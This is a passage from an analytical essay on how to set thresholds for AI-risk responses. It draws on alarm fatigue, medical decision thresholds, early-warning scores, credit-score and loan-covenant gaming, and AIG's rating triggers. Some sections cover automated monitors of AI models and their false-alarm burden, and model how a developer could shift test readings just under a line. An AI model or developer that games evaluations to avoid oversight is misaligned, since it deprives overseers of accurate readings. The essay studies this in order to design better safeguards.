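A sharp line causes an additional problem when someone takes readings repeatedly. If the true value stays near the line, noise will push the readings back and forth across it, and each crossing can set off a new alarm. One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a persistent irregular heartbeat averaging 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor's limit was 130. Over six days the monitor gave 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and nearly as many for the irregular rhythm, although staff already knew about both.

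Industrial plants have long had similar trouble. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes a count of 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift at an Esso plant. EEMUA 191, an industry guide, recommends an average of no more than one every ten minutes in normal running, or 72 in a 12-hour shift. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites research in which operators tended to acknowledge flickering alarms before finding out where they came from, so a dangerous condition could develop unnoticed.

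Engineers reduce flickering in two main ways. **Hysteresis** sets the line for ending an alarm lower than the line for starting it, so a small dip does not switch the alarm off. A **delay timer** starts the alarm only after the reading has stayed over the line for some time. The table below applies both to ten readings with a line at 100. With hysteresis, the alarm ends only when a reading falls below 95. With the delay, it starts only on the third reading in a row at or above 100.

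| Reading | 98 | 101 | 99 | 102 | 101 | 103 | 99 | 101 | 97 | 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain line | – | on | – | on | on | on | – | on | – | – |
| Hysteresis | – | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | – |
| Delay | – | – | – | – | – | on | – | – | – | – |
| Both | – | – | – | – | – | on | on | on | on | – |

The simple threshold produces three alarms from one episode, while the other rules produce one each. Hysteresis starts the alarm as early as the simple threshold does, but keeps it on at readings of 99 and 97. The delay filters out brief crossings, but starts the alarm four readings later.

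Whether a delay is safe depends on how fast harm develops. Drew and colleagues examined 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding a patient whose implanted device was already treating it. Only 12 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the alarms and kept all 12. A 30-second delay would have removed nearly all the unnecessary alarms, but patients in cardiac arrest would have waited half a minute for help, which Drew and colleagues considered too extreme.

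Requiring several high readings in a row also makes misses more likely. On the imaginary index introduced at the start, requiring three readings of 100 or more in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm for a model at 98 from 31% to 3%, but raises the chance of missing a model at 102 from 31% to 67%. Averaging the three readings is a better compromise, with a 19% chance of error in each case. Repeating a test works only if the errors are independent. If the test leaves out the hardest part of an attack, repeating it will give the same misleading result.

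Engineers also rank alarms by how bad the consequences would be and how quickly someone must act, so that operators know which to deal with first. This works only if few alarms get the top rank, and common industry guidance is to keep that to about 5% of them. Under ANSI/ISA-18.2, the main American standard for process plants, this work continues throughout an alarm system's life, from design through operation and maintenance (exida, *When Good Alarms Go Bad*, 2018). The San Francisco hospital similarly turned one of its heart-rhythm alarms into a silent message, because the alarm was false 95% of the time and needed no treatment even when it was true. The hospital expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

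### What carries over to AI triggers

The alarm research applies most directly to the automatic monitors that watch what AI models do, which can produce alerts all day. Dangerous requests are likely to be very rare. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous, and a monitor caught 90% of dangerous requests but wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, only about one in 5,600 of its alerts would be correct. Human reviewers would stop taking the alerts seriously. A developer would need a monitor with a far lower false alarm rate, or a second automatic check before an alert reached a person.

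A second check also helps with rarer and more important triggers, such as a test score that could lead to a halt in training. In the earlier example, 15% of alarms were real. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of confirmed alarms would be real, but the share of real problems detected would fall from 90% to 81%. This supports OpenAI's framework, in which a high score leads to closer study before any large response. It also supports staged levels, as long as the first level requires little time or effort. The students kept taking unreliable alarms seriously when they could check them in eight seconds. It is less clear whether a company would do the same when a check takes weeks and delays a release.

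The lesson for graded rules depends on who carries out the response. If a computer adjusts the amount of monitoring as readings change, frequent small errors waste some computing power but don't tire anyone. If managers have to approve each adjustment, they could get so many minor alerts that they learn to approve them without checking.

Hysteresis and delays suit indicators that move up and down, such as the speed of AI progress. The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for automated research includes a delay, since fast progress must last three months before it counts. One unusually good month would not trigger a response, but a year's worth of extra progress would happen before the alarm started, which may be too late if the response takes months to prepare. Neither method helps much with an irreversible decision, such as publishing a model's weights.

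The most serious problem with the comparison is that triggers for catastrophic AI risk offer no similar chance to tune settings or practise responses. In one month, the San Francisco researchers collected enough alarms to see which ones were useless, and the hospital changed its settings. The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, before the experiment began. Suppose an AI risk trigger fired twice a year and 15% of its alarms were real. Estimating that percentage to within ten percentage points would take about 49 alarms, or more than 24 years, and the models and tests would have changed many times by then.

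Developers may not know which alarms were false. A nurse can check an alarm by looking at the patient, but a developer that restricts a model after a worrying test will rarely find out whether anyone would have used it in an attack. Volcano scientists face a similar difficulty. In 1976 the authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, and the major eruption they feared never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* says that later assessments judged the evacuation justified, while failures to warn, as at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, drew lasting criticism. It adds that trust suffers most when people take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. This is easier with staged alert levels than with a single threshold.

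Developers could make up for some of the missing experience by running their tests on models whose abilities they already know, including models they have trained to have a dangerous skill. They could then estimate how often the tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm. To use the formula, they would still need to know how common the danger is among new models.

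## When is a cut-off unavoidable? Evidence from medical decisions

Doctors, unlike AI developers, usually know roughly how common a disease is among patients with a given set of symptoms, so they have been able to work out when uncertain evidence justifies treatment. Some of their decisions need a sharp cut-off, but fewer than everyday medical practice would suggest.

### The treatment threshold

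Suppose a patient may have an infection, no further test is available, and the doctor must either give a drug with unpleasant side effects or send the patient home. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely the disease must be for treatment to be worthwhile. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. Let *P* be the probability that the patient is sick. The benefit, *B*, is how much better off treatment leaves a sick patient, and the harm, *H*, is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one.

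Over many similar patients, treatment gains an average of *P* × *B* from those who are sick and loses (1 − *P*) × *H* from those who are not. The two are equal when

*P* = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*),

and the doctor should treat if the probability is higher than this. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Out of 1,000 patients who each have a 10% chance of being sick, 100 gain nine units each and 900 lose one unit each, so treating them all makes no difference on balance. At 20%, the gain is 1,800 units and the loss only 800. Signal detection theory balances the same two errors, but sets the line on a test reading instead of a probability.

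The threshold for treatment can be at almost any probability of disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

The threshold also depends on the patient's values, so two patients who agree on all the medical evidence can still need different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues apply a version of the formula to people who have had a blood clot and could take a drug that prevents another but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose the drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots. If a patient thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 2% ÷ 0.8, or 2.5%. If the patient thinks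 a bleed is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 7.5%.

Doctors have not used the original formula much. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have usually seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Still, a threshold is hard to avoid when the only options are to treat or not, because anyone who treats some patients and not others has one, even if they have never calculated it.

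### A middle range for testing

Often the doctor can order another test before deciding. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaced the single threshold with two. Below the testing threshold, disease is so unlikely that the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the test-treatment threshold, disease is so likely that the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor orders the test and acts on the result.

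The positions of the two lines depend on how good the test is and how much harm it does. Let *s* be the share of sick patients the test detects, *f* the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, and *T* the harm of the test itself. Then

testing threshold = (*f* × *H* + *T*) ÷ (*f* × *H* + *s* × *B*)

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − *f*) × *H* − *T*) ÷ ((1 − *f*) × *H* + (1 − *s*) × *B*).

Suppose a test detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, and the benefit of treatment is still nine times the harm.

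| Harm of the test, compared with treating a healthy patient | Do nothing below | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 49% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 24% |
| 76.5% | 10% | 10% |

With a nearly harmless test, the single threshold at 10% becomes a range from about 1% to 49%. The range narrows as the test becomes more harmful, and in the last row only the 10% threshold remains.

For an AI developer, the main harm of further testing is usually the delay and any damage a deployed model does in the meantime. OpenAI uses a middle range of this kind when it studies a high score more closely. The medical model suggests that a developer also needs an upper threshold above which it stops studying the AI model and acts. Without one, a company that doesn't want to act can always order another study.

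The calculation above treats the test result as either positive or negative, although many tests give a number. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that this simplification leads doctors to test too little. If a patient has a 70% chance of being sick, a negative result lowers that chance to about 20%. This is still above the 10% threshold for treatment, so the doctor would treat anyway and the test seems useless. But a reading far below the usual cut-off would be much more reassuring than one just below it, and could justify withholding treatment. If the readings follow bell curves and the doctor can choose the cut-off to suit each patient, the nearly harmless test is worth doing for patients with up to about an 87% chance of being sick, instead of 49%.

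### Cutting the evidence too early

*Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which varies by degree, and a yes-or-no decision to act. A doctor needs a cut-off to make that decision, but need not divide the evidence into two categories beforehand. Medical researchers often do so anyway, by recording a blood marker as "high" or "low" before they combine it with anything else.

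Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, argue that splitting a continuous measurement into two groups wastes a good deal of statistical power, and that searching the data for the "best" cut-off produces serious bias. A review of cancer research, *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, compares the loss to discarding a third of the data. That figure is about right when the measurement follows a bell curve, the outcome rises in a straight line with it, and the researcher splits the patients at the middle. The split then keeps 2 ÷ π, or 64%, of the information, so 200 patients provide about as much information as 127 with exact measurements. Three equal groups keep 79%, and five keep 90%.

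Splitting patients into two groups also creates a false jump in risk between those just below the cut-off and those just above it, and hides the true shape of the relationship. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out that nobody can detect a curve from two groups. If AI developers published only whether each model was above or below a threshold, outsiders could not tell from those results whether danger jumps there.

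The loss matters most when a decision rests on several tests. Suppose a model's true score on the imaginary index of AI capability is 102, the line is at 100, and each test has a standard error of 4 points. The developer runs nine independent tests. If it averages the nine scores and compares the result with 100, it will wrongly place the model below the line about 7% of the time. If it marks each test as a pass or a fail and goes with the majority, it will do so 11% of the time. Both methods end in a yes-or-no answer, but the second discards how far each score was from the line.

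The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed has this weakness, because a model that regularly completes 30 of the simulated attack's 32 steps counts the same as one that fails at the third. The number of completed steps would be a better basis for the decision, even if the decision had to be yes or no.

### Treatments that come in doses

A doctor who can vary the dose may not need a cut-off at all. Suppose a treatment's benefit is again nine times its harm at the full dose, but the first part of the dose does most of the good. Half a dose gives 75% of the benefit and half the harm. More generally, a fraction *d* of the full dose gives a benefit of *B* × (2*d* − *d*²) and a harm of *H* × *d*. The doctor should raise the dose until a little more would add as much expected harm as expected benefit, which happens when

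*d* = 1 − (1 − *P*) × *H* ÷ (2 × *P* × *B*),

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number.

| Probability of disease | Best dose | Best choice if only the full dose is available |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | 50% | Either |
| 20% | 78% | Full |
| 50% | 94% | Full |

At 10%, giving everyone the full dose is no better than giving nobody anything, but half a dose is better than both.

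The gradual rise depends on the first part of the dose doing more good than the rest. If half a dose gave only half the benefit, the best choice would be nothing below 10% and the full dose above it, even though the doctor could give any amount in between. The same is true if half a dose does almost no good, as when too little antibiotic fails to clear an infection. A graded response therefore makes sense only when intermediate responses are possible and the smaller ones do enough good.

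### Newborns on either side of 1,500 grams

Hospitals often use cut-offs even for care that they could adjust by degrees. Doctors class a baby as having "very low birth weight" if it weighs less than 1,500 grams, and many hospitals give these babies more intensive care. *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle, Kowalski and Williams, 2010) uses this cut-off to measure what the extra care achieves, because babies just above and just below it should be almost identical.

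The study covered American births from 1983 to 2002. Among babies just above the 1,500-gram line, 5.5% died within a year. The rate was about one percentage point lower just below the line, even though lighter babies are normally at greater risk. Hospitals also spent about $4,000 more on each baby below the line, on top of a baseline of about $40,000. If the extra care caused the difference in deaths, each life saved cost roughly $550,000, far less than the several million dollars at which US government agencies usually value preventing a death. In that case, babies slightly above the line should have had the extra care too.

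Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010), in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, think the difference came from the scales. Hospitals with cheaper scales tend to record weights in round numbers, and their patients are poorer and less healthy on average. Babies recorded at exactly 1,500 grams or at 53 ounces (1,503 grams) count as above the line, so the group just above it contains too many sick babies.

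Barreca and colleagues tested this by looking for the same effect where no medical rule applied. They drew lines at every 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000 and examined four measures of mortality. When they compared only babies very close to a line, all 84 estimates suggested that being just below the line was safer. When they left out the babies with rounded weights, the effect at 1,500 grams almost disappeared.

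Almond and colleagues replied that without the babies nearest the line, their estimate shrank but was still large, and that the effect was concentrated in lower-quality hospitals. In *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement*, Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson (2013) also found benefits in Chile and Norway, where babies who received extra care under the same rule were less likely to die and later did better in school. The extra care probably helps some babies, but the American figure of one percentage point is too fragile to rely on. The cut-off either deprives babies at 1,510 grams of useful care for no medical reason or gives babies at 1,490 grams expensive treatment that does them little good.

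### A score with staged responses

British hospitals use a scheme that keeps more of the evidence. Nurses measure a patient's breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and score each from 0 (normal) to 3. They add 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. The total, from 0 to 20, is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). The Royal College of Physicians, the doctors' professional body, introduced the score in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. The responses in the table come from its *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017).

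| Score | How often staff check the patient | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Nobody extra |
| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more |
| 3 on any one sign | At least hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | A clinician trained in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
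| 7 or more | Continuously | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The frequency of checks could in principle rise smoothly with the score. The College chose a few steps instead because busy staff have to remember and apply the rules, and it worried that they would never use a complicated scheme. Sending a specialist team is closer to an all-or-nothing act, so it needs a trigger.

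Adding up the signs, rather than responding whenever any one of them is extreme, lets staff notice a patient who is moderately unwell in several ways. The Royal College of Physicians cites an analysis in which adding a single-sign trigger would have increased the workload by 40% and detected only 3% more of the patients who went on to deteriorate. Hospitals lose some accuracy when they reduce the total to a single cut-off. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, a study of 1,586 emergency patients, found that the full score ranked a patient who went on to intensive care above one who did not about 72% of the time, compared with below 70% for any single cut-off.

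Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, examined more than 100,000 admissions to a large hospital in Birmingham. They took each patient's first score of the day and checked whether the patient died or had an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. They excluded patients whose doctors had already decided against resuscitation. The risks in the second column are calculated from their counts.

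| Score | Risk at exactly this score | Share of cases caught by a line here | Patients assessed for each case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 66% | 141 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 55% | 84 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 46% | 52 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 37% | 34 |
| 7 | 2.8% | 26% | 25 |

The risk climbs steeply but does not jump at 5, where the urgent response begins. It about doubles from 4 to 5 and slightly more than doubles from 5 to 6. The line is a judgement about how to weigh the benefits of responding against the burdens. By the treatment threshold, responding to a patient with a 0.8% risk makes sense only if the benefit of an urgent assessment for a patient who is about to deteriorate is at least 125 times the burden of assessing one who is not.

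Responding to alerts takes considerable staff time. Nurses in Birmingham recorded an average of 4.5 scores per patient per day. If each assessment took an hour, responding to every score of 5 or more would occupy nearly eight full-time clinicians for every 100 beds. Lowering the threshold enough to catch another tenth of the cases would double the number of alerts.

It is less clear that the score saves lives. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, combined 11 studies and found that the odds of dying were 21% lower with the score. But the reduction appeared only in studies that compared a hospital before and after it adopted NEWS, and other things may have changed over the same period. A randomised trial in Belgium and a comparison of English hospitals covering 13 million patients both found no difference in deaths. No study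 found that the score did harm. Scott and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have unsuitable response rules or not follow them properly, in which case a better score would not help much.

Refining the score has not helped much either. NEWS2 added a separate oxygen scale for patients with one kind of breathing failure. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* found that, among nearly 49,000 patients at risk of that condition, NEWS2 was slightly worse than the original NEWS at identifying those who would die within a day.

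### Which AI responses need a line

The medical cases suggest sorting AI responses by whether a developer can adjust them and whether a partial response does any good.

| Response | Adjustable? | Does a partial response help? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Yes | Usually | Graded |
| Limits on access | Yes, across many users or requests | Usually, though one attacker who gets through may be enough | Graded, or staged if people apply it |
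| Testing effort | Yes | Yes | Graded |
| Security for a model's weights | Partly | Only if it stops the thieves in question | Staged levels |
| Publishing the weights | No, and nobody can undo it | No | Cut-off |
| Halting a training run | Hardly, though the developer can restart it | Seldom | Cut-off |

Halting a run and publishing weights are both all-or-nothing, but only halting can be reversed. A developer can halt a run, do more tests, and resume if the results are reassuring, but it has to do its testing before it publishes weights. A developer could also slow a training run by giving it fewer computers. If the finished model would be dangerous, this only postpones the danger, which helps if the developer uses the time to prepare safeguards.

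Different all-or-nothing responses may need different cut-offs. Suppose a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of damage, and either keeping its weights private or halting its training would prevent all of it. If the model is safe, the developer loses only one unit by keeping the weights private, because it can still sell access to the model, but loses 50 by halting training. The treatment threshold is then about a 0.1% chance of danger for keeping the weights private and 5% for halting training. Because the losses differ, the responses are worth triggering at different levels of evidence, which is a better argument for staged levels than the wish to make each step small.

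The numbers are invented, and changing them can change the thresholds considerably. A halt may prevent much less damage if rivals are training similar models. If it prevents only a tenth of the 1,000 units, the threshold for halting rises from 5% to 33%. This somewhat supports the exception METR allowed in 2023 for a developer whose rivals pose an unacceptable risk, although a company that wants to continue has a motive to assume that its own halt would achieve little.

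Graded responses also affect where the cut-offs should go. If a developer has tightened monitoring and access as the evidence of danger grew, and these measures already prevent 60% of the damage, a halt can prevent only the remaining 400 units. The threshold for halting then rises from 5% to 11%. A developer that has taken no such measures should halt on weaker evidence.

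## Gaming near the line: evidence from credit

The medical examples left out deliberate manipulation, since patients have little reason to fake a blood pressure reading. But a developer that faces costly restrictions at a score of 100 has a good reason to report 99. Lenders have long dealt with this problem, because borrowers know which numbers matter and have money at stake.

### A model of gaming

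Suppose a developer can lower its model's reading on the imaginary index of dangerous capability by *g* points, without making the model any safer, at a cost of *g*²/2. Each extra point costs more than the last, perhaps because the developer starts by choosing convenient test settings and ends up misleading auditors. The full response would cost the developer 8.

With a step at 100, a developer saves 8 by getting below the line, so it will shift the reading by up to 4 points (4²/2 = 8). Every model with a true level between 100 and 104 gets a reading just under 100, and developers of all other models report honestly.

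Under a ramp from 90 to 110, each point costs the developer 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. The developer lowers the reading until shifting it further would cost as much as it saves, which happens at *g* = 0.4. The reading is therefore 0.4 points too low for nearly every model on the ramp. The totals below assume one model per point on the scale.

| | Step | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Models that shift | 100 to 104 | Nearly all from 90 to 110 |
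| Size of the shift | 2 points on average | 0.4 points |
| Share of the full response each avoids | 100% | 2% |
| Total shift | 8 points | 8 points |
| Total response avoided | 4 full responses | 0.4 of a full response |
| Total spent on gaming | 10.7 | 1.6 |

Readings move by the same total amount under both rules, but developers avoid ten times as much of the response under the step. A small fixed cost of gaming, say 0.1 for finding someone willing to help, would widen the gap. On the ramp, gaming saves each developer only 0.08 after its other costs, which is less than the fixed cost, so nobody would bother. Under the step, the fixed cost would hardly change anything.

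The ramp's advantage depends on larger shifts being harder to make. If every developer could lower a reading by 2 points without effort, but no further, each rule would lose the equivalent of two full responses. Gaming a step also leaves a cluster of readings just under the line and a gap just above it, which an investigator can look for. A shift of 0.4 points everywhere leaves no such pattern.

### Mortgages at a credit score of 620

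American lenders use the FICO score, which mostly runs from 500 to 800, to judge how likely a person is to miss payments. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised caution with borrowers who scored below 620. A borrower who scores 619 has practically the same risk of missing payments as one who scores 620.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) studied more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. Among loans made with little or no proof of income, about twice as many went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below it. The borrowers just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often. The difference was 10–25% of the average default rate, which was about 5% within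 two years. Interest rates and the size of the loan relative to the home's value were similar on both sides of 620.

Keys and colleagues think investors were more willing to buy loans above the line. A lender that expects to sell a loan loses little if the borrower defaults, so it has less reason to check what the score leaves out, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. Loans with full documentation fit this explanation. The number of these loans doubled at a different cutoff, 600, but defaults did not rise significantly, probably because the paperwork left lenders less to discover.

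Borrowers apparently did not manipulate their scores. Deliberately raising a score usually takes three to six months, and the pattern returned too quickly for manipulation to explain it after New Jersey and Georgia repealed laws that had made loans harder to sell. This was not strictly gaming, because the scores stayed accurate while the loans became riskier. It is closer to the complacency that critics of sharp thresholds worry about.

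Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, dispute that the prospect of selling loans made lenders less careful above a credit score of 620. Their data included loans that lenders had kept. For loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at 620, from a base of 23.2%. The share of loans that lenders sold did not rise there, and if anything fell by 0.6 points. If lenders were no more likely to sell a loan above the line, the prospect of selling it cannot explain why they were less careful.

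The rival explanation is that lenders were following instructions. In 1995 Freddie Mac told them to make a "particularly detailed review" of borrowers with credit scores below 620, and the software most lenders used had the same cutoff. Bubb and Kaufman show that such a rule can be sensible when a check has a fixed cost. Suppose a check costs 1% of the loan and catches a tenth of the people who would default, and a default loses the whole loan. The check pays for itself only if the borrower's chance of default is above 10%. Just above that line, the lender rejects one applicant in a hundred and 9.1% of the rest default, while just below it the lender checks nobody and 10% default.

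Keys, Seru and Vig returned to the question in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), using data on both sold and bank-held loans. They found that the share of loans sold and the time taken to sell them both affected how carefully subprime lenders checked borrowers with little documentation. They and their colleagues had also objected that Bubb and Kaufman pooled two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other supplying private investors. Bubb and Kaufman replied that 18% of the loans in their sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, and that the cutoff persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down.

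Bubb and Kaufman seem to have the better explanation of the line at 620, although that doesn't show that selling loans was harmless. On either account, lenders checked less carefully just above the line, and more of those loans failed. An AI developer could similarly skip a slow laboratory study because a quick test came out slightly under the threshold. Requiring the slower study for some models below the threshold, perhaps a random sample, would reduce that risk.

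### Loan covenants

Business loans match the model more closely. A covenant in such a loan is the borrower's promise to keep a financial measure within a limit, such as debt below four times annual earnings. A breach lets the lender demand the whole loan back at once, even if the company has never missed a payment.

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, used a database of private loan agreements and found clear support for the idea that managers act to avoid breaching loan covenants. Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the work and found that the result held from 2000 to 2019, except for the most common covenant, which limits debt relative to EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax and some other costs).

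Poor data may explain the exception. Researchers usually estimate how close a company is to its limit from standardised accounts, but loan contracts define earnings in their own ways. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) instead used the figures companies reported under their contracts.

About 96% of the breaches that appeared in the estimated data had not happened. In the companies' own figures, 30.0% of readings fell in the band just inside the limit and 0.6% in the band just outside it. Readings for the debt-to-EBITDA covenant also bunched just inside the limit.

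The step in the model produces the same pattern, but bunching doesn't prove that companies falsified their accounts. Vishay Intertechnology, an electronics manufacturer, told investors that it could postpone capital spending to stay within its covenants. Postponing that spending really does leave a company with more cash. Lenders also sometimes excuse a breach before it happens. The cluster inside the limit therefore includes companies that were cautious or renegotiated, as well as those that reported false figures.

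Researchers also disagree about the consequences of a breach. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) compared companies on either side of their limits between 1994 and 2005. After a breach, quarterly investment fell by about 1% of the company's capital, which was a 13% drop from the earlier level of investment. The fall was 2.3% of capital for companies with a single lender and 0.3% for those with a large group of lenders.

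Their method treats companies just inside and just outside the limit as nearly identical, which is doubtful if companies can choose which side they fall on. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* uses the reported figures and confirms that investment is lower after a breach, but traces the difference to companies far from the limit. The difference disappears among companies within 50% of the limit. Falling profits could have caused both the breach and the cut in investment.

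Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023) found in *Losing Control?* that lenders resolved more than half of covenant breaches without any important change to the loan. A covenant is thus a sharp line with a discretionary response, since crossing it gives the lender the right to investigate and renegotiate. That discretion should reduce gaming somewhat. In the model, if the penalty of 8 applies only half the time, the largest worthwhile shift falls from 4 points to 2.8.

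Lenders have also loosened their covenants. The share of American public companies reporting a covenant breach each year fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019. Griffin and colleagues found no sign that companies had become better at manipulating their accounts, but lenders had used fewer covenants and set looser limits. The share of healthy companies that breached fell from over 5% to under 0.5%, but the share of distressed companies that breached also fell, from above 70% to about 50%. Missing distressed companies is expensive for lenders, who recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less from bankrupt companies that had not breached a covenant first.

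Griffin and colleagues attribute the looser limits mainly to a shift towards larger public companies, whose loans are costlier to renegotiate, and partly to investor optimism in the 2010s. AI developers could also press for looser thresholds, and those that succeed would not need to game their readings.

### When crossing the line makes things worse

A credit rating grades a company's ability to repay, but contracts often attach sharp triggers to that rating. AIG, an American insurer, sold credit default swaps, which required it to compensate buyers if certain mortgage investments failed. Buyers could demand collateral, meaning assets that guarantee payment, as those investments lost value, and more collateral if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself.

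AIG disclosed in a quarterly filing how much more collateral its counterparties could demand after a downgrade, and ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) quotes the filing. Based on figures for 31 July 2008, a downgrade to A1 by Moody's and A+ by Standard & Poor's would let counterparties call for up to about $13.3 billion, and a downgrade one notch further would let them call for about $1.2 billion more. On 15 September, Moody's cut AIG's rating from Aa3 to A2 and Standard & Poor's cut it from AA− to A−, taking both ratings past both thresholds at once, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Agencies Downgrade AIG* (2008).

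Standard & Poor's gave AIG's "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs" as one reason for downgrading it. The downgrade forced AIG, which had already posted $16.5 billion in collateral, to find another $14.5 billion, according to a timeline by the news organisation ProPublica. The Federal Reserve pledged $85 billion the next day.

Suppose each dollar of collateral a company pays out weakens confidence enough to cause *k* dollars of further collateral calls. A first call of $1 billion then grows to a total of $1 billion ÷ (1 − *k*), which is $2 billion if *k* is 0.5 and $10 billion if *k* is 0.9. With a sharp trigger, a large call comes when the company is weakest. Graded calls also cause further calls, but they begin earlier, when the company can still raise money, as AIG did in May 2008 when it raised $20 billion from private investors.

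Besides the triggers, AIG had a problem in its separate securities-lending business, which put money into mortgage investments and lost at least $21 billion, according to McDonald and Paulson's *AIG in Hindsight* (2014). Federal aid authorised for the company eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to *Financial Crisis* (2011), a review by the GAO, the congressional auditor. An AI rule could have a similar fault if crossing a threshold cut off a developer's income just as the developer had to pay for new safeguards. Requiring the developer to set money aside at earlier levels would help.

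### Pricing loans by risk

Lenders can also charge gradually higher interest rates as risk rises. Subprime lenders did this based on the borrower's credit score, debts and documentation, and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. When the rate changes smoothly with the score, there is no special reason to aim for a particular score.

However, the price is only as accurate as the information used to set it. Rajan, Seru and Vig studied subprime loans from 1997 to 2006 in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. As lenders sold more of their loans, interest rates depended more on recorded facts such as the credit score. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period then predicted too few defaults in the later one, especially among borrowers with low scores and little documentation.

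A lender gains little by discovering that a borrower is about to lose a job if it will soon sell the loan and charges the same rate to everyone with the same recorded facts. Risky borrowers can then get loans at every score, without clustering where investors might notice them. A charge on AI developers based on test scores would have the same weakness, because a developer could neglect any danger the tests left out.

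### Steps and slopes in theory

Economists have studied the same choice in contracts between an employer and a manager whose effort the employer cannot see. James Mirrlees showed in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975 and published in 1999, that a contract with a sharp threshold can come close to the best possible one. Under this contract, the employer pays a fixed wage and imposes a severe penalty only after an extremely bad result.

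Suppose a manager's results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. The mean is 100 if the manager is careful and 98 if they cut corners, which saves them one unit of effort. The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter cutting corners, and how much of that penalty a careful manager can expect to suffer through bad luck.

| Penalty applies below | Penalty needed | Average penalty for a careful manager |
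|---|---|---|
| 96 | 6.7 | 1.06 |
| 88 | 206 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 321,000 | 0.09 |

A result below 96 is about twice as likely if the manager has cut corners, while one below 80 is 12 times as likely. A lower cutoff therefore separates managers who cut corners from careful ones more reliably, so careful managers bear less risk. But as the cutoff falls, the penalty soon becomes larger than anyone could pay, and the employer has to know the exact odds of results that almost never happen.

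The step also works badly if the manager can watch results build up and adjust. A manager safely above the line in November can relax for the rest of the year, and one far below it may give up or gamble. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), proved that in one such setting the best contract raises pay in a straight line with output, because an extra unit of output then earns the manager the same at every moment. They assumed steady random noise and a manager whose dislike of risk doesn't depend on wealth.

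In the standard simple version, the manager's share of each extra unit of output is

1 ÷ (1 + *r* × *c* × *σ*²),

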